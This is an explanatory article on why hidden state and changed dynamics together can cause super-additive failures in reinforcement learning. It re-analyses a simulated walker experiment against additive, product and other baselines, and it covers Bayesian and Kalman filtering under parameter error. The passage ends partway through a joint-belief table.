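# Why hidden state and changed dynamics together can cause outsized failures in reinforcement learning

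## State uncertainty, dynamics uncertainty and the additive prediction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and energy systems, often in simulation. Once in use, a controller may face two kinds of uncertainty that its training did not cover. State uncertainty means it cannot determine exactly what situation it is in, because a sensor is missing, noisy or late. Dynamics uncertainty means it cannot predict exactly how its actions now change the situation, for example after a mechanical fault or on a slippery floor.

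A single fault can produce both state uncertainty and dynamics uncertainty. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026) describes a four-legged robot on wheels that is driving towards a goal when one wheel works loose. The controller receives no report of the fault, only position readings that drift away from the planned path. Either the robot's position estimate is wrong, or the wheels no longer respond to commands as they used to. If the estimate is wrong, the robot needs to check its position against a landmark, whereas if a wheel is loose, it needs to steer differently. But judging how far the estimate is off requires knowing how the wheels behave, and working that out requires knowing where the robot has been.

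### The Markov decision process and its partially observable form

The standard mathematical description of a control problem of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. A state describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next; for the robot, this includes at least its position, heading and speed. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and the reward function R gives the expected reward for taking an action in a state. The next state depends only on the present state and action, which is called the Markov property.

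A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward that the agent collects while following it, usually with a discount on later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

In an MDP, the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Its actions may have very uncertain effects, but it always observes its current state.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption. It adds a set Ω of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. Because the agent can't observe the state directly, its policy must rely on past observations and actions. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, for example, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) give their policy a window of the 32 most recent observations and actions. In the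 older approach of Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent maintains a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and uses it to choose an action.

Their smallest example is a corridor of four squares. The goal is the third square, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. Suppose the agent starts with equal belief in the three plain squares, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief in squares 1, 2 and 4 should now be 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. This calculation depends on the 0.9 success probability. If a fault had lowered it to 0.5, the same move and observation would give 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, making square 1 the most likely instead of the least likely.

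*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) represents the uncertain part of the dynamics with a parameter θ in the transition function T(s′ | s, a, θ). Here θ stands for whatever governs the response to an action, such as the slip of a loose wheel, the mass of a load or the friction of a floor. The drifting robot is unsure of both s and θ, so a full description of what it knows would be a joint belief over the two.

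### Why researchers studied the two problems apart

Each of the two main research traditions made its problem manageable by assuming that the other's problem was absent. POMDP methods came out of operations research, and *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) presents them as a way of finding good control strategies "given a complete model of the environment". Their standard example is an office robot whose motors slip and whose sensors misread corridors as corners. The robot often does not know where it is, but it has a correct map and correct error rates for its motors. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) calls the assumption of known dynamics a key shortcoming of POMDP methods, but the assumption remains common. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds a belief tracker to large language models, takes its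 model from the specification of the environment and describes this as the standard setup for canonical benchmarks. It also warns that none of its guarantees hold if the model is badly wrong.

Robust reinforcement learning deals with uncertainty about the dynamics. A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set of candidates, and the agent looks for the policy with the best return under the worst candidate. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game against an opponent, nature, who picks the probabilities. The theory was first developed for settings where the agent sees the state, and the paper notes that work on robust POMDPs, where the state is hidden, is limited. This is partly because the problem is hard. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that computing an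 optimal policy over an infinite horizon is already undecidable for an ordinary POMDP, and robust POMDPs are at least as hard.

Theorists have since begun to combine the two lines of work. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) looks for a single policy that is robust across a discrete set of possible POMDPs. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) treats the ordinary POMDP as a robust POMDP whose uncertainty set has one member.

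Experimental practice has moved more slowly. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems, including hidden state and delays. They wrote that researchers had worked on the obstacles individually but had done little on algorithms that address all of them. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which a user can disturb the observations, the actions and the environment, separately or together. Its main experiments, however, mostly apply one type of disturbance at a time, such as random noise on a simulated runner's state readings or, in a different run, on its actions. Jeen and colleagues also test noisy and flickering sensors in one experiment and altered mass and damping in another.

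Results of this kind apply to the disturbance tested and do not automatically carry over to others. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of methods depended on which part of the system was altered. They conclude that good performance under one kind of change does not establish robustness to others.

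### Fixed, switching and drifting dynamics

"Unknown dynamics" covers several situations that make different demands on the agent. In one, θ is unknown but fixed. Bovy and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that has a dented blade and drifts with a constant but unknown probability. Every flight provides evidence about the same number, and *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* notes that a fixed parameter considerably simplifies the inference.

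θ may instead change once, as when the robot's wheel works loose halfway through a run. Data from before the fault now describe a machine that no longer exists, and the agent has to notice the change before it can start to relearn. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) represents such cases with one transition function up to a given time and another after it, with further switches possible. In *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) the switches come at irregular times within an episode, and without any signal to the agent.

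Finally, θ may keep changing, as it does for a drone in wind. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models this with a hidden parameter that follows a random process such as a noisy sine wave. The agent's estimate of a drifting parameter is always somewhat out of date, however much data it collects. But earlier values may return, which can make old experience useful again.

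When the state is visible and nature sets the probabilities for each state and action independently, a policy in a robust MDP has the same worst-case value whether nature must fix θ at the start or may choose it again at every visit. Bovy and colleagues prove that when the state is hidden, these two assumptions can lead to different optimal values. Hiding the state can therefore change how uncertain dynamics affect the worst case, though the theorem does not predict how a trained neural network will behave.

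The boundary between s and θ is partly a matter of convention. Usually s denotes what changes from step to step, and θ what changes slowly or not at all. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that motor wear, a hidden part of the machine's condition, often looks like changing dynamics to an agent that cannot observe it.

### Two descriptions of an action delay

An action delay is a lag between choosing an action and its taking effect. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, writes a delay of m steps as a change in the dynamics:

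sₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | sₜ, aₜ₋ₘ).

On this description, the robot responds to commands in a new way, because it turns now in response to a command from m steps ago. The same survey also classes delayed feedback as a structured form of partial observability. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) formalizes this reading by adding the queue of m pending actions to the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with no delay. An agent that looks only at sₜ is missing the part of the state that contains the queued commands. It issued those commands itself, so it can remember them, provided that it knows how long the delay is. But the enlarged problem has |A|ᵐ times as many states, which is 1,024 times as many with four actions and a delay of five steps.

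According to the thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), sensor delays and actuator delays are equivalent and add up, so a two-step sensor delay and a three-step actuator delay together act like a five-step delay in either place. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) states the equivalence only for constant delays.

In their experiments on a simulated walking robot, Banerjee and Goan treat a delayed actuator as a change in the dynamics, but in their formula for scoring uncertainty they treat the same delay as a loss of information about the state. Both descriptions are legitimate, so a test that combines masked sensors with a delay can be read either as a mixture of hidden state and changed dynamics or as a mixture of two kinds of hidden state.

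### The additive prediction and excess loss

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the sensors, the actuators or the environment, made to test a policy. A combined condition applies two or more perturbations at once. Write L(A) for the return that a policy loses under perturbation A alone, L(B) for its loss under B alone, and L(A,B) for its loss under both. The additive prediction for the combined condition is L(A) + L(B), and the excess loss is whatever remains:

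excess loss = L(A,B) − [L(A) + L(B)].

Suppose a delivery robot normally earns a return of 100. With a blurred camera it earns 90, and with a loose wheel it earns 80. The losses are 10 and 20, so the additive prediction for both problems together is a loss of 30. If the robot earns only 45 with both, it has lost 55, which is 25 more than predicted. This difference is the excess loss, and it is called super-additive when it is positive. If the robot instead earns 78, it has lost 22 and the excess loss is −8. This could happen if the loose wheel slows the robot, giving it more time to correct for the blurred camera. Tests have found both negative excess losses and large positive ones. Banerjee and Goan report one setting with a predicted loss of 46% and an observed loss of 77%, but only about 13% of their 120 configurations had an excess loss of more than 5% of normal performance.

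Both signs also appear in a problem small enough to work out by hand. Derman and colleagues consider a machine with two states that switches state at each step with probability p, whatever the agent does. The agent earns a point whenever its action matches the state. With an action delay of m steps, the best fixed rule for choosing an action from the state earns a fraction

(1 + (2p − 1)ᵐ) / 2

of the maximum return. Start from p = 1 and no delay. A three-step delay alone costs nothing, because the agent can work out exactly which state the machine will be in. Lowering p to 0.9 alone also costs nothing, because the agent sees the state before it acts. The additive prediction is therefore zero, yet the two changes together cost 24% of the return.

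The next example takes p = 0.9 as the normal condition and combines two delays instead. A two-step sensor lag alone causes an 18% loss and a three-step actuator lag alone causes a 24% loss, so the additive prediction is 42%. Together they produce a five-step lag, which causes a loss of only 34%. In all these cases the agent follows the best fixed rule for its condition, so none of the loss comes from a failure to learn. An agent that did not know p or m could do worse.

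Testing perturbations one at a time invites adding because it leaves the combined loss unmeasured, and a sum is the simplest way to fill the gap. Measuring every combination is expensive: ten perturbations make 45 pairs, before anyone varies their strength. Adding is also reasonable when both perturbations are mild. If x is the strength of a sensor perturbation and y the strength of a change in dynamics, the loss for small values is roughly

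ax + by + cxy,

leaving aside terms in x² and y², which single tests do pick up. A test with y = 0 measures ax, and a test with x = 0 measures by. The coefficient c drops out of both, so single-perturbation tests, however many there are, cannot reveal its size or its sign.

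## The simulated walker experiment and its additive baseline

Banerjee and Goan applied perturbations to a simulated two-legged robot, both singly and together. Their headline result is a 77% loss under combined perturbations, compared with the 46% predicted by adding the individual losses. But in about three-quarters of their 120 configurations, the combined loss was no larger than the sum of the individual losses.

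### The walker and its four conditions

The robot comes from Walker2d, a standard task in the software library Gymnasium. The Farama Foundation's documentation, *Walker2D*, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso and two legs. The agent sets the torque at six joints and receives 17 readings, which cover the torso's height and tilt, the joint angles and nine velocities. At every step it earns one point for keeping the robot upright, plus the robot's forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. A step lasts 0.008 seconds, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. The episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian, about 57 degrees.

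Under these rules, a fall reduces the return much more than a stumble does. A walker moving at two metres per second earns about three points a step. If it falls at step 230, it loses the reward for the other 770 steps, or 77% of its return, even if it walked perfectly until then.

Banerjee and Goan trained their agent for eight million steps with recurrent proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. "Recurrent" means that the policy network has a memory, so it could in principle use earlier readings to make up for a missing sensor. But the agent trained only under standard conditions, so it never practiced this.

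They then tested the agent in four conditions: the standard environment, masked sensors (for example, hidden joint angles), changed dynamics (delayed actuators or a heavier torso), and masked sensors combined with changed dynamics. In the runs that the paper plots, which use a delay, the perturbations begin after step 50, less than half a second into the episode. The walker keeps a stable forward speed with either perturbation alone but falls with both. These tests measure how well a policy copes with new conditions after it has finished training. They did not use the paper's proposed remedy, a controller that probes its own dynamics.

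In the main case, masked sensors alone reduced performance by 19% and changed dynamics alone by 27%. With both, the walker kept only 23% of its normal performance. This 77% loss was 31 percentage points more than the 46% expected from adding the two separate losses.

### The results across 120 configurations

Banerjee and Goan count a super-additive failure as meaningful only if the excess is above 5%, which was the case in about 13% of the configurations. In a further 12% the excess was positive but smaller, and they do not treat these as reliable instances.

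| Combined loss compared with the additive prediction | Share | Configurations out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher by more than 5% of normal performance | 13% | 16 |
| Higher by a smaller amount | 12% | 14 |
| Equal or lower | 75% | 90 |

In the worst cases the excess was more than 20%, and in a single configuration it reached 52%.

Only a quarter of the configurations showed a positive excess, compared with the half or so expected if losses added and only measurement error disturbed the sums. The typical combined loss was therefore smaller than the sum of the separate losses. Excess losses of 31% and 52% also look too large to be ordinary scatter. A bell curve with a quarter of its area above zero and 13% above 5% is centred at about −8%, and the largest of 120 draws from it would typically be about 22%. The true distribution need not be a bell curve, but the figures suggest a large group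 of mild or offsetting combinations and a few that fail in a different way.

Delays appeared to make such failures more common. About 23% of the configurations with an action delay met the 5% criterion, compared with about 9% of those without one. The paper does not give the sizes of the two groups. The percentages are consistent with 9 failures among 40 configurations with a delay and 7 among 80 without, and also with 7 among 30 with a delay and 8 among 90 without.

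Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if delay made no difference. That probability is 0.048 for the split of 40 and 80 and 0.054 for the split of 30 and 90, on either side of the conventional threshold of 0.05. For the split of 40 and 80, it would have been 0.09 if just one of the nine delay failures had fallen below the 5% mark, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 12% to 38% with a delay and from 4% to 17% without. These calculations also treat the configurations as independent, although many presumably differ only in the strength of a perturbation. The comparison is a reason to study delays further but does not establish that they raise the failure rate.

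Later in the paper, Banerjee and Goan give different rates for what seems to be the same comparison. These are 60% with delays, 23% for "instantaneous physical perturbations" and 25% overall. The overall rate matches the count of all positive excesses, including the marginal ones. But the three rates are consistent only if about six or seven of the 120 configurations had a delay, and the earlier rates of 23%, 9% and 13% are possible only if at least 30 did. The paper does not explain the difference.

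### What one selected case can show

Banerjee and Goan describe the 77% loss as "a representative high-severity setting", so it represents only the severe cases, a minority of the 120 configurations. They give the 13% rate in the main text and a figure caption, and call the effect infrequent in the text. The abstract gives the 77% and 46% figures without the rate, though it says only that such failures "can emerge". Elsewhere they write, less carefully, that "performance degrades catastrophically when these challenges combine", although by their own criterion this happened in at most one configuration in eight.

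Selecting a case for its large excess also tends to overstate that excess. An excess loss combines the average returns measured under four conditions: normal, each perturbation alone, and both together. If the errors in these averages are independent and of equal size, the error in the excess is twice the error in each average. For example, if each average has a standard error of 2.5% of normal performance, the excess has a standard error of 5%. With that error, about 19 of the 120 configurations would pass the 5% criterion by chance even if none had a true interaction, and the largest excess would be about 13%.

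An error of that size would not be unusual. If the standard deviation of returns between episodes is 25% of normal performance, reducing the error to 2.5% takes 100 episodes per condition. The paper does not report the number of episodes per condition. The number of configurations just above the 5% mark is therefore uncertain, and so is the 13% rate. The headline excess of 31% is more reliable, because an error of 5% would hardly ever produce an excess that large.

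The paper also reports a significance test for the combination of masked sensors and delay that it plots. The interaction has a p-value below 0.0001, and the combined loss is 413.19 units larger than the sum of the separate losses. Multiplying the p-value by 120, a strict correction for having picked one configuration out of 120, still leaves it at about 0.01. The paper does not name the test. It also does not give the normal return, so a reader cannot convert the 413 units into a percentage. If they correspond to the headline case's 31%, the normal return was about 1,330. A walker that only stood upright for a full episode would earn about 1,000, so either this policy walked slowly or the two results come from different configurations.

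The paper also gives little information about random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training and testing. Two policies that differ only in their training seed can end up with different gaits and different weaknesses. Banerjee and Goan report one seed, 1024, in an appendix on calibrating κ, their proposed measure of how strongly the two uncertainties depend on each other, but they do not state how many policies they trained. If they trained only one, the significance test shows that this policy fails under the combined condition, and more episodes would only confirm that. We would still not know whether a second policy would fail in the same configurations, or in 13% of them.

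The paper also does not list the configurations, including which sensors were missing, how long the delays lasted or how heavy the torso was. It gives only examples of the perturbations, and it does not identify the change in dynamics behind the headline case. The missing list matters because the 13% rate depends on the mix of tests. Adding 120 very mild combinations would roughly halve it with no change to the robot.

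### The product prediction and other baselines

Adding their separate effects is only one way to define what two perturbations would do together if they did not interact. Ecologists have the same problem when they study how organisms cope with two stressors at once, such as warming and pollution, and they call such a definition a null model. *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems* compares additive, multiplicative and dominance null models.

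The multiplicative model corresponds to the product prediction, which multiplies the fractions of performance that remain under each perturbation. In the headline case these are 0.81 and 0.73. Their product is 0.59, so the predicted loss is 41%. In general, if the single losses are a and b, the predicted loss is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab.

The product prediction is lower than the additive prediction by ab, which is about 5 percentage points in the headline case, so using it raises the excess from 31% to 36%. If each perturbation does harm on its own, every configuration that met the 5% criterion against the sum also meets it against the product, and others may too. For example, if two perturbations each cause a 40% loss and together cause a 75% loss, the combined loss is 5 points below the additive prediction but 11 points above the product prediction.

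The choice between these models depends partly on how much the runs ruined by each stressor overlap. Suppose every run either succeeds or fails completely, and that masked sensors alone ruin 19% of runs and changed dynamics alone ruin 27%. *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors* explains that the multiplicative model assumes uncorrelated sensitivities to the two stressors. For the walker, the two sets of ruined runs would overlap only by chance, and 59% of runs would escape both. The dominance model, in which the stronger stressor decides the outcome, implies a strong positive correlation. Masked sensors would ruin only runs that the changed dynamics would also ruin, so the combined loss would be 27%. The additive prediction is correct if the two sets do not overlap at all.

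Since a fall ends the episode, another natural baseline adds the risks of falling. Suppose that the walker earns the same reward at each step until it falls, that it never falls under normal conditions, and that each perturbation creates a constant risk of a fall. The fraction of the return that it keeps is then

(1 − e⁻ˣ) / x,

where x is the number of falls to expect in a full-length episode if the walker could get up each time. A loss of 19% corresponds to x = 0.44 and a loss of 27% to x = 0.67. If the risks add, x is 1.10 and the loss is 39%. To lose 77%, the walker would need x = 4.3, almost four times the combined risk that this baseline predicts.

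| Baseline | What it assumes | Predicted loss | Excess in the headline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The stronger perturbation decides | 27% | 50% |
| Added fall risks | Risks of falling add | 39% | 38% |
| Product | Fractions kept multiply | 41% | 36% |
| Additive | Losses add | 46% | 31% |

The additive baseline gives the smallest excess of the four, so the headline result does not depend on a favourable choice of baseline. The rate of super-additive cases is more sensitive to that choice. *Quantifying synergistic interactions*, a meta-analysis of chemical and parasitic stressors, found less synergy with the additive model than with the multiplicative one. It cites a similar result for insect pests and plant diseases, where the share of synergistic cases was 4% with addition and 9% with multiplication. Banerjee and Goan's rate could also rise with a multiplicative baseline, but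 the increase cannot be calculated without the loss from each factor alone in each configuration.

### Floors on performance

If two perturbations each reduce performance by 60%, the additive baseline predicts a combined loss of 120%. But a robot whose return can't fall below zero can lose at most 100%. Even if it collapses immediately under the combined condition, the excess is −20%, so a total failure counts as sub-additive. The product baseline predicts a loss of 84% in the same case, and its prediction can never exceed 100%.

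Walker2d has such a floor in practice. The agent earns a point for each upright step, so its return can become negative only if it moves backwards at more than about one metre per second. If a perturbation starts after step 50, the floor is higher because the walker has already earned its reward for the first 50 steps, which is about 5% of the return for a policy that normally completes all 1,000 steps.

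The excess loss therefore can't exceed 100% minus the sum of the single losses. A configuration whose single losses add up to 95% or more can't meet the 5% criterion, however badly the robot performs under both perturbations. An excess of 52% is possible only if the single losses add up to 48% or less. A very large excess can occur only when the walker tolerates each perturbation alone but collapses under both, which is also the most striking pattern in the study.

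*Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors* makes the same point about populations and biomass, which cannot fall below zero. The sum of single effects can easily predict a value below that limit, and a deviation from the sum then does not imply a mechanistic interaction. *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems* replaces negative predictions with zero. For the walker, this would mean capping the predicted loss at 100%. A total collapse would then no longer count as an offset, but a configuration whose predicted loss reaches the cap still could not show a positive excess.

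The floor thus makes the 13% hard to interpret. If 40 of the 120 configurations had single losses too large to leave room for a 5% excess, the rate among the rest would be 16 out of 80, or 20%. The 90 configurations without a positive excess may also include both cases where the perturbations offset each other and cases where the robot's performance had little room to fall further. Distinguishing these cases would require the single and combined losses for each configuration. The clearest evidence of an offset would be a combined loss smaller than the larger single loss, because adding a perturbation would then have improved performance.

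### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Floors are one example of a more general problem, which is that an interaction can appear or disappear depending on how researchers scale the outcome. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan call such interactions removable.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, illustrates this with a hypothetical memory experiment. People recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and their recall drops more steeply in one condition than in another. The experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, not the quality of the stored information, so the steeper drop doesn't necessarily mean that forgetting is faster in that condition. Loftus draws four rising curves that could connect the two quantities. Under two of them, forgetting is faster in the condition with the steeper drop. Under the third it is equally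 fast in both conditions, and under the fourth it is slower.

The walker's return may depend on its stability in a similarly indirect way. Suppose the walker normally has a stability margin of 10 units, masked sensors take away 3 and changed dynamics take away 4. The margin is then 7 or 6 with one perturbation and 3 with both, so there is no interaction in the margin. Now suppose these margins of 10, 7, 6 and 3 yield the returns in the headline case, which are 100%, 81%, 73% and 23% of normal. This curve is plausible because it levels off at the top, where extra stability adds little reward. If the 23% return corresponded to a margin of 4 instead, the two perturbations would partly offset each other in the margin but still produce a large excess loss in the return.

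Loftus shows that this kind of rescaling can remove or reverse an interaction unless the interaction is a crossover, meaning that the order of the conditions under one factor depends on the other factor. In the headline case, masking the sensors hurts performance whether or not the dynamics change, and changing the dynamics hurts performance whether or not the sensors are masked. The interaction is therefore not a crossover, and rescaling can remove it.

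The interaction could disappear if the effects are measured by the risk of falling. If the risk and the reward per step are constant, as before, but the unperturbed walker falls in about 9% of its full-length runs, the reported losses imply that masked sensors multiply its risk of falling by about 5.85, changed dynamics by 8.4 and the two together by 49. Since 5.85 × 8.4 is about 49, there is no interaction if the risks are expected to multiply, but there is a large one if they are expected to add.

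*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) explains why such cases are so common. If two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both, so finding an interaction is of little interest in itself. In the data used in the paper, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither risk factor, 0.67% with asbestos exposure alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Adding the separate increases to the 0.11% baseline predicts a risk of 1.51% for people with both factors, far below the actual 4.50%, while multiplying the relative risks predicts 5.79%, which is too high.

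They recommend reporting both measures and choosing between them according to the purpose of the analysis. For deciding where to intervene, they favour the additive scale because it counts the cases that an intervention would prevent. In their example, removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although someone comparing relative risks would choose the opposite order. The same reasoning applies to repairing the walker. If it has both faults of the headline case, restoring its sensors reduces the loss from 77% to 27%, which recovers 50% of normal performance. If only the sensors are faulty, the same repair recovers 19%. An engineer who wants to maximize return needs to know about this difference, whether or not it would disappear on some scale of stability.

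Some interactions don't depend on the scale of measurement. VanderWeele and Knol describe "pure" interactions, in which one factor has no effect unless the other is present. The two-state machine with a three-step delay was an example. Each factor alone caused no loss, but the two together caused a loss of 24%, and no rescaling can make two losses of zero add up to that.

Experiments with more than two levels of each perturbation can provide further evidence. Loftus describes a test called double cancellation for designs with at least three levels of each factor. Suppose that some rescaling of the return makes the effects add. The rescaled return is then u + v, where u depends on the sensors and v on the delay, each with levels 1, 2 and 3. If

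u₃ + v₂ > u₂ + v₃ and u₂ + v₁ > u₁ + v₂,

adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives

u₃ + v₁ > u₁ + v₃.

Rescaling does not change which of two returns is larger, so researchers can check all three inequalities on the original data. If the first two hold and the third fails, no rescaling can remove the interaction. The 120 walker configurations may contain a suitable grid, but the test would require the individual returns.

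### What survives a change of baseline

The additive prediction has one objective advantage over the product prediction. If every run either succeeds or fails, a combined failure rate above the additive prediction means that some runs fail only when both perturbations are present. For example, if 19% of runs fail with masked sensors alone and 27% fail with changed dynamics alone, at most 46% can fail under one perturbation or the other. If 77% fail with both, at least 31% must fail only when both are present. VanderWeele and Knol call this a mechanistic interaction, and their version of the argument holds even if a perturbation sometimes helps. A combined failure rate of 43% would exceed the product prediction but would not show such an interaction, because the two perturbations could reach that rate by each ruining mostly different runs.

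The walker's returns are not all or nothing, and Banerjee and Goan do not report how often it fell. But if most of the loss came from falls, then by a similar argument, the walker must in some runs have fallen earlier with both perturbations than it would have with either one. That conclusion holds even if the interaction disappears on a scale of stability or relative risk. It also remains true that adding the two losses, or multiplying the fractions kept, would have badly overestimated the walker's performance in the headline case. The 13% rate and the comparison between delays and other changes are less robust, because both depend on the baseline, the 5% criterion, the floor and the choice of configurations.

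None of this identifies the cause of the collapse. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a disease that develops in two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One exposure raises the probability of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the probability of the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% or 0.05% with only one, and 0.10% with both. The combined risk exceeds the sum of the two single risks, although neither exposure changes what the other one does.

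A fall could work in the same way. The walker may fall only when it stumbles and then fails to recover. Masked sensors could make stumbles more frequent, and a delay could make recoveries less likely to succeed. Banerjee and Goan offer a different explanation, in which the agent can't tell whether its prediction errors come from a wrong estimate of its state or from changed dynamics. The losses they report fit both explanations. Deciding between them would require examining what the agent can infer from its observations and how errors in its estimates of state and dynamics affect each other.

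## Why estimating the state and learning the dynamics depend on each other

An error in the agent's estimate of the state leads to errors in its estimate of the dynamics, and vice versa. Banerjee and Goan blame the walker's collapse on this circular dependence. But the agent can test combinations of possible states and dynamics against its observations without settling either one first, as engineers were already doing in the 1970s.

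### One step of a Bayesian filter

A Bayesian filter is a procedure for keeping a belief about the state up to date. Each step has two parts. The filter first predicts, using the dynamics to carry the old belief b forward through the action a:

b⁻(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a, θ) b(s).

It then corrects this prediction by multiplying the probability of each state by the probability of the observation o in that state:

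b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) b⁻(s′).

The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The dynamics parameter θ appears only in the prediction, but a wrong θ also affects the final belief, because the correction starts from a wrong prediction.

The Kalman filter does this for linear systems with normally distributed noise. Its belief is a bell curve, so it stores only a best estimate and a variance. For a sensor that measures the state directly, the correction is

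new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction).

The gain K lies between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the sensor is precise compared with the prediction.

Suppose that the wheels of the drifting robot normally carry it 1 metre per step, but a loose wheel reduces this to 0.8 metres. A filter that still uses the old value puts the robot another 0.2 metres too far ahead at every step, and each correction removes a fraction K of the accumulated error. The error settles where the two balance, at an average of

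0.2 × (1 − K) / K metres.

With K = 0.5, the systematic error in the position estimate is 0.2 metres. With K = 0.1, the right gain for a sensor with about seven times as much noise, it is 1.8 metres. The same loose wheel therefore causes nine times as much error when the sensor is poor. If the filter had the correct value for the wheels, there would be no systematic error with either sensor.

El Kolei (2013), in *Propagation of initial errors on the parameters*, derived how a small parameter error affects a Kalman filter in general. The worked example is a quantity that keeps a fraction φ of its value at each step and receives a random push. The true fraction is 0.7, but the filter uses 0.85. The filter's error then contains an extra term, −0.15(1 − K) times the previous state, where K is the Kalman gain. The estimate is biased because the expected error given all the readings is no longer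 zero.

With El Kolei's noise levels, the wrong fraction raises the long-run mean squared error of the state estimate only slightly, from 0.225 to 0.234. With ten times the sensor noise variance, it raises the error from 0.486 to 0.535, a penalty about six times as large. At a hundred times the original noise variance, the penalty is only half as large as at ten times, because the filter gives the readings so little weight that its estimate stays near zero with either fraction.

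A wrong parameter can also make a filter underestimate its error. If the true fraction is 0.85 and the filter uses 0.7, it calculates an error variance of 0.225, but the actual mean squared error is 0.261. An agent that relied on the calculated variance would give too little weight to new readings.

### How state errors distort the dynamics

If the agent could see the state, learning the dynamics in El Kolei's example would be easy. It could plot each value against the previous one and fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope would approach 0.7. If it plots sensor readings instead, the slope approaches

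0.7 × V / (V + R),

where V is the variance of the true values and R the variance of the sensor noise. Here V is 0.59 and R is 0.5, so the slope is 0.38. Noise in the earlier reading spreads the points sideways and flattens the line, and more data only makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer. With ten times the noise variance, the slope is 0.07. An agent that ignored sensor noise would therefore mistake a worse sensor for a change in the dynamics.

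Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. *Joint State and Parameter Estimation Using the Partial Errors-in-Variables Principle* (2024) frames joint state and parameter estimation this way. In the simple example, the agent can easily correct the error by dividing the covariance of readings two steps apart by the covariance of readings one step apart, because independent sensor noise does not affect the covariance between readings taken at different times. The ratio approaches 0.7, even though the agent never observes the true state.

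Learning from filtered estimates instead of raw readings introduces a different error. When the robot's wheel works loose, the filter predicts an advance of 1 metre but the robot advances 0.8. With K = 0.1, the correction removes only a tenth of the difference, so the position estimate advances by 0.98 metres on average in the first step. An agent that learned from this estimate would conclude that the wheel was almost sound, largely because the filter's predictions are based on a sound wheel. The estimated advance takes 2 steps to come within 0.05 metres of the true advance with K = 0.5, but 14 steps with K = 0.1. Poor sensing therefore delays the evidence of the fault and also increases the harm from it.

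Learning a model from noisy data can be worse than keeping a wrong one. *An Investigation of Extended Kalman Filtering in the Errors-in-Variables Framework* (Linden, Vinsonneau and Burnham, 2007) simulated a system with noise in the records of both its inputs and its outputs. A Kalman filter with fixed, inaccurate parameters removed about 25% of the input noise and 26% of the output noise, while a filter that also estimated the parameters removed 43% and 50%. With five times the input noise variance, the parameter estimates became more biased. The learning filter then removed only 17% of the input noise, compared with 40% for the fixed filter, though it still removed slightly more of the output noise (20% versus 18%).

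### Keeping one belief about both

A joint belief b(s, θ) assigns a probability to every combination of state and dynamics. If θ is fixed, the update is

b′(s′, θ) ∝ O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a, θ) b(s, θ).

In effect, the agent runs one filter for each candidate θ. When a candidate gives the actual observation a low probability, the agent shifts weight from it to the others. The agent doesn't need to know s or θ in advance, because it compares predicted observations with actual ones.

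In the four-square corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues, suppose that the agent is also unsure whether its moves succeed with probability 0.9 or 0.5, and gives the two rates equal probability. After the same first move east, its joint belief is:

| Success rate | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
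| Total | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

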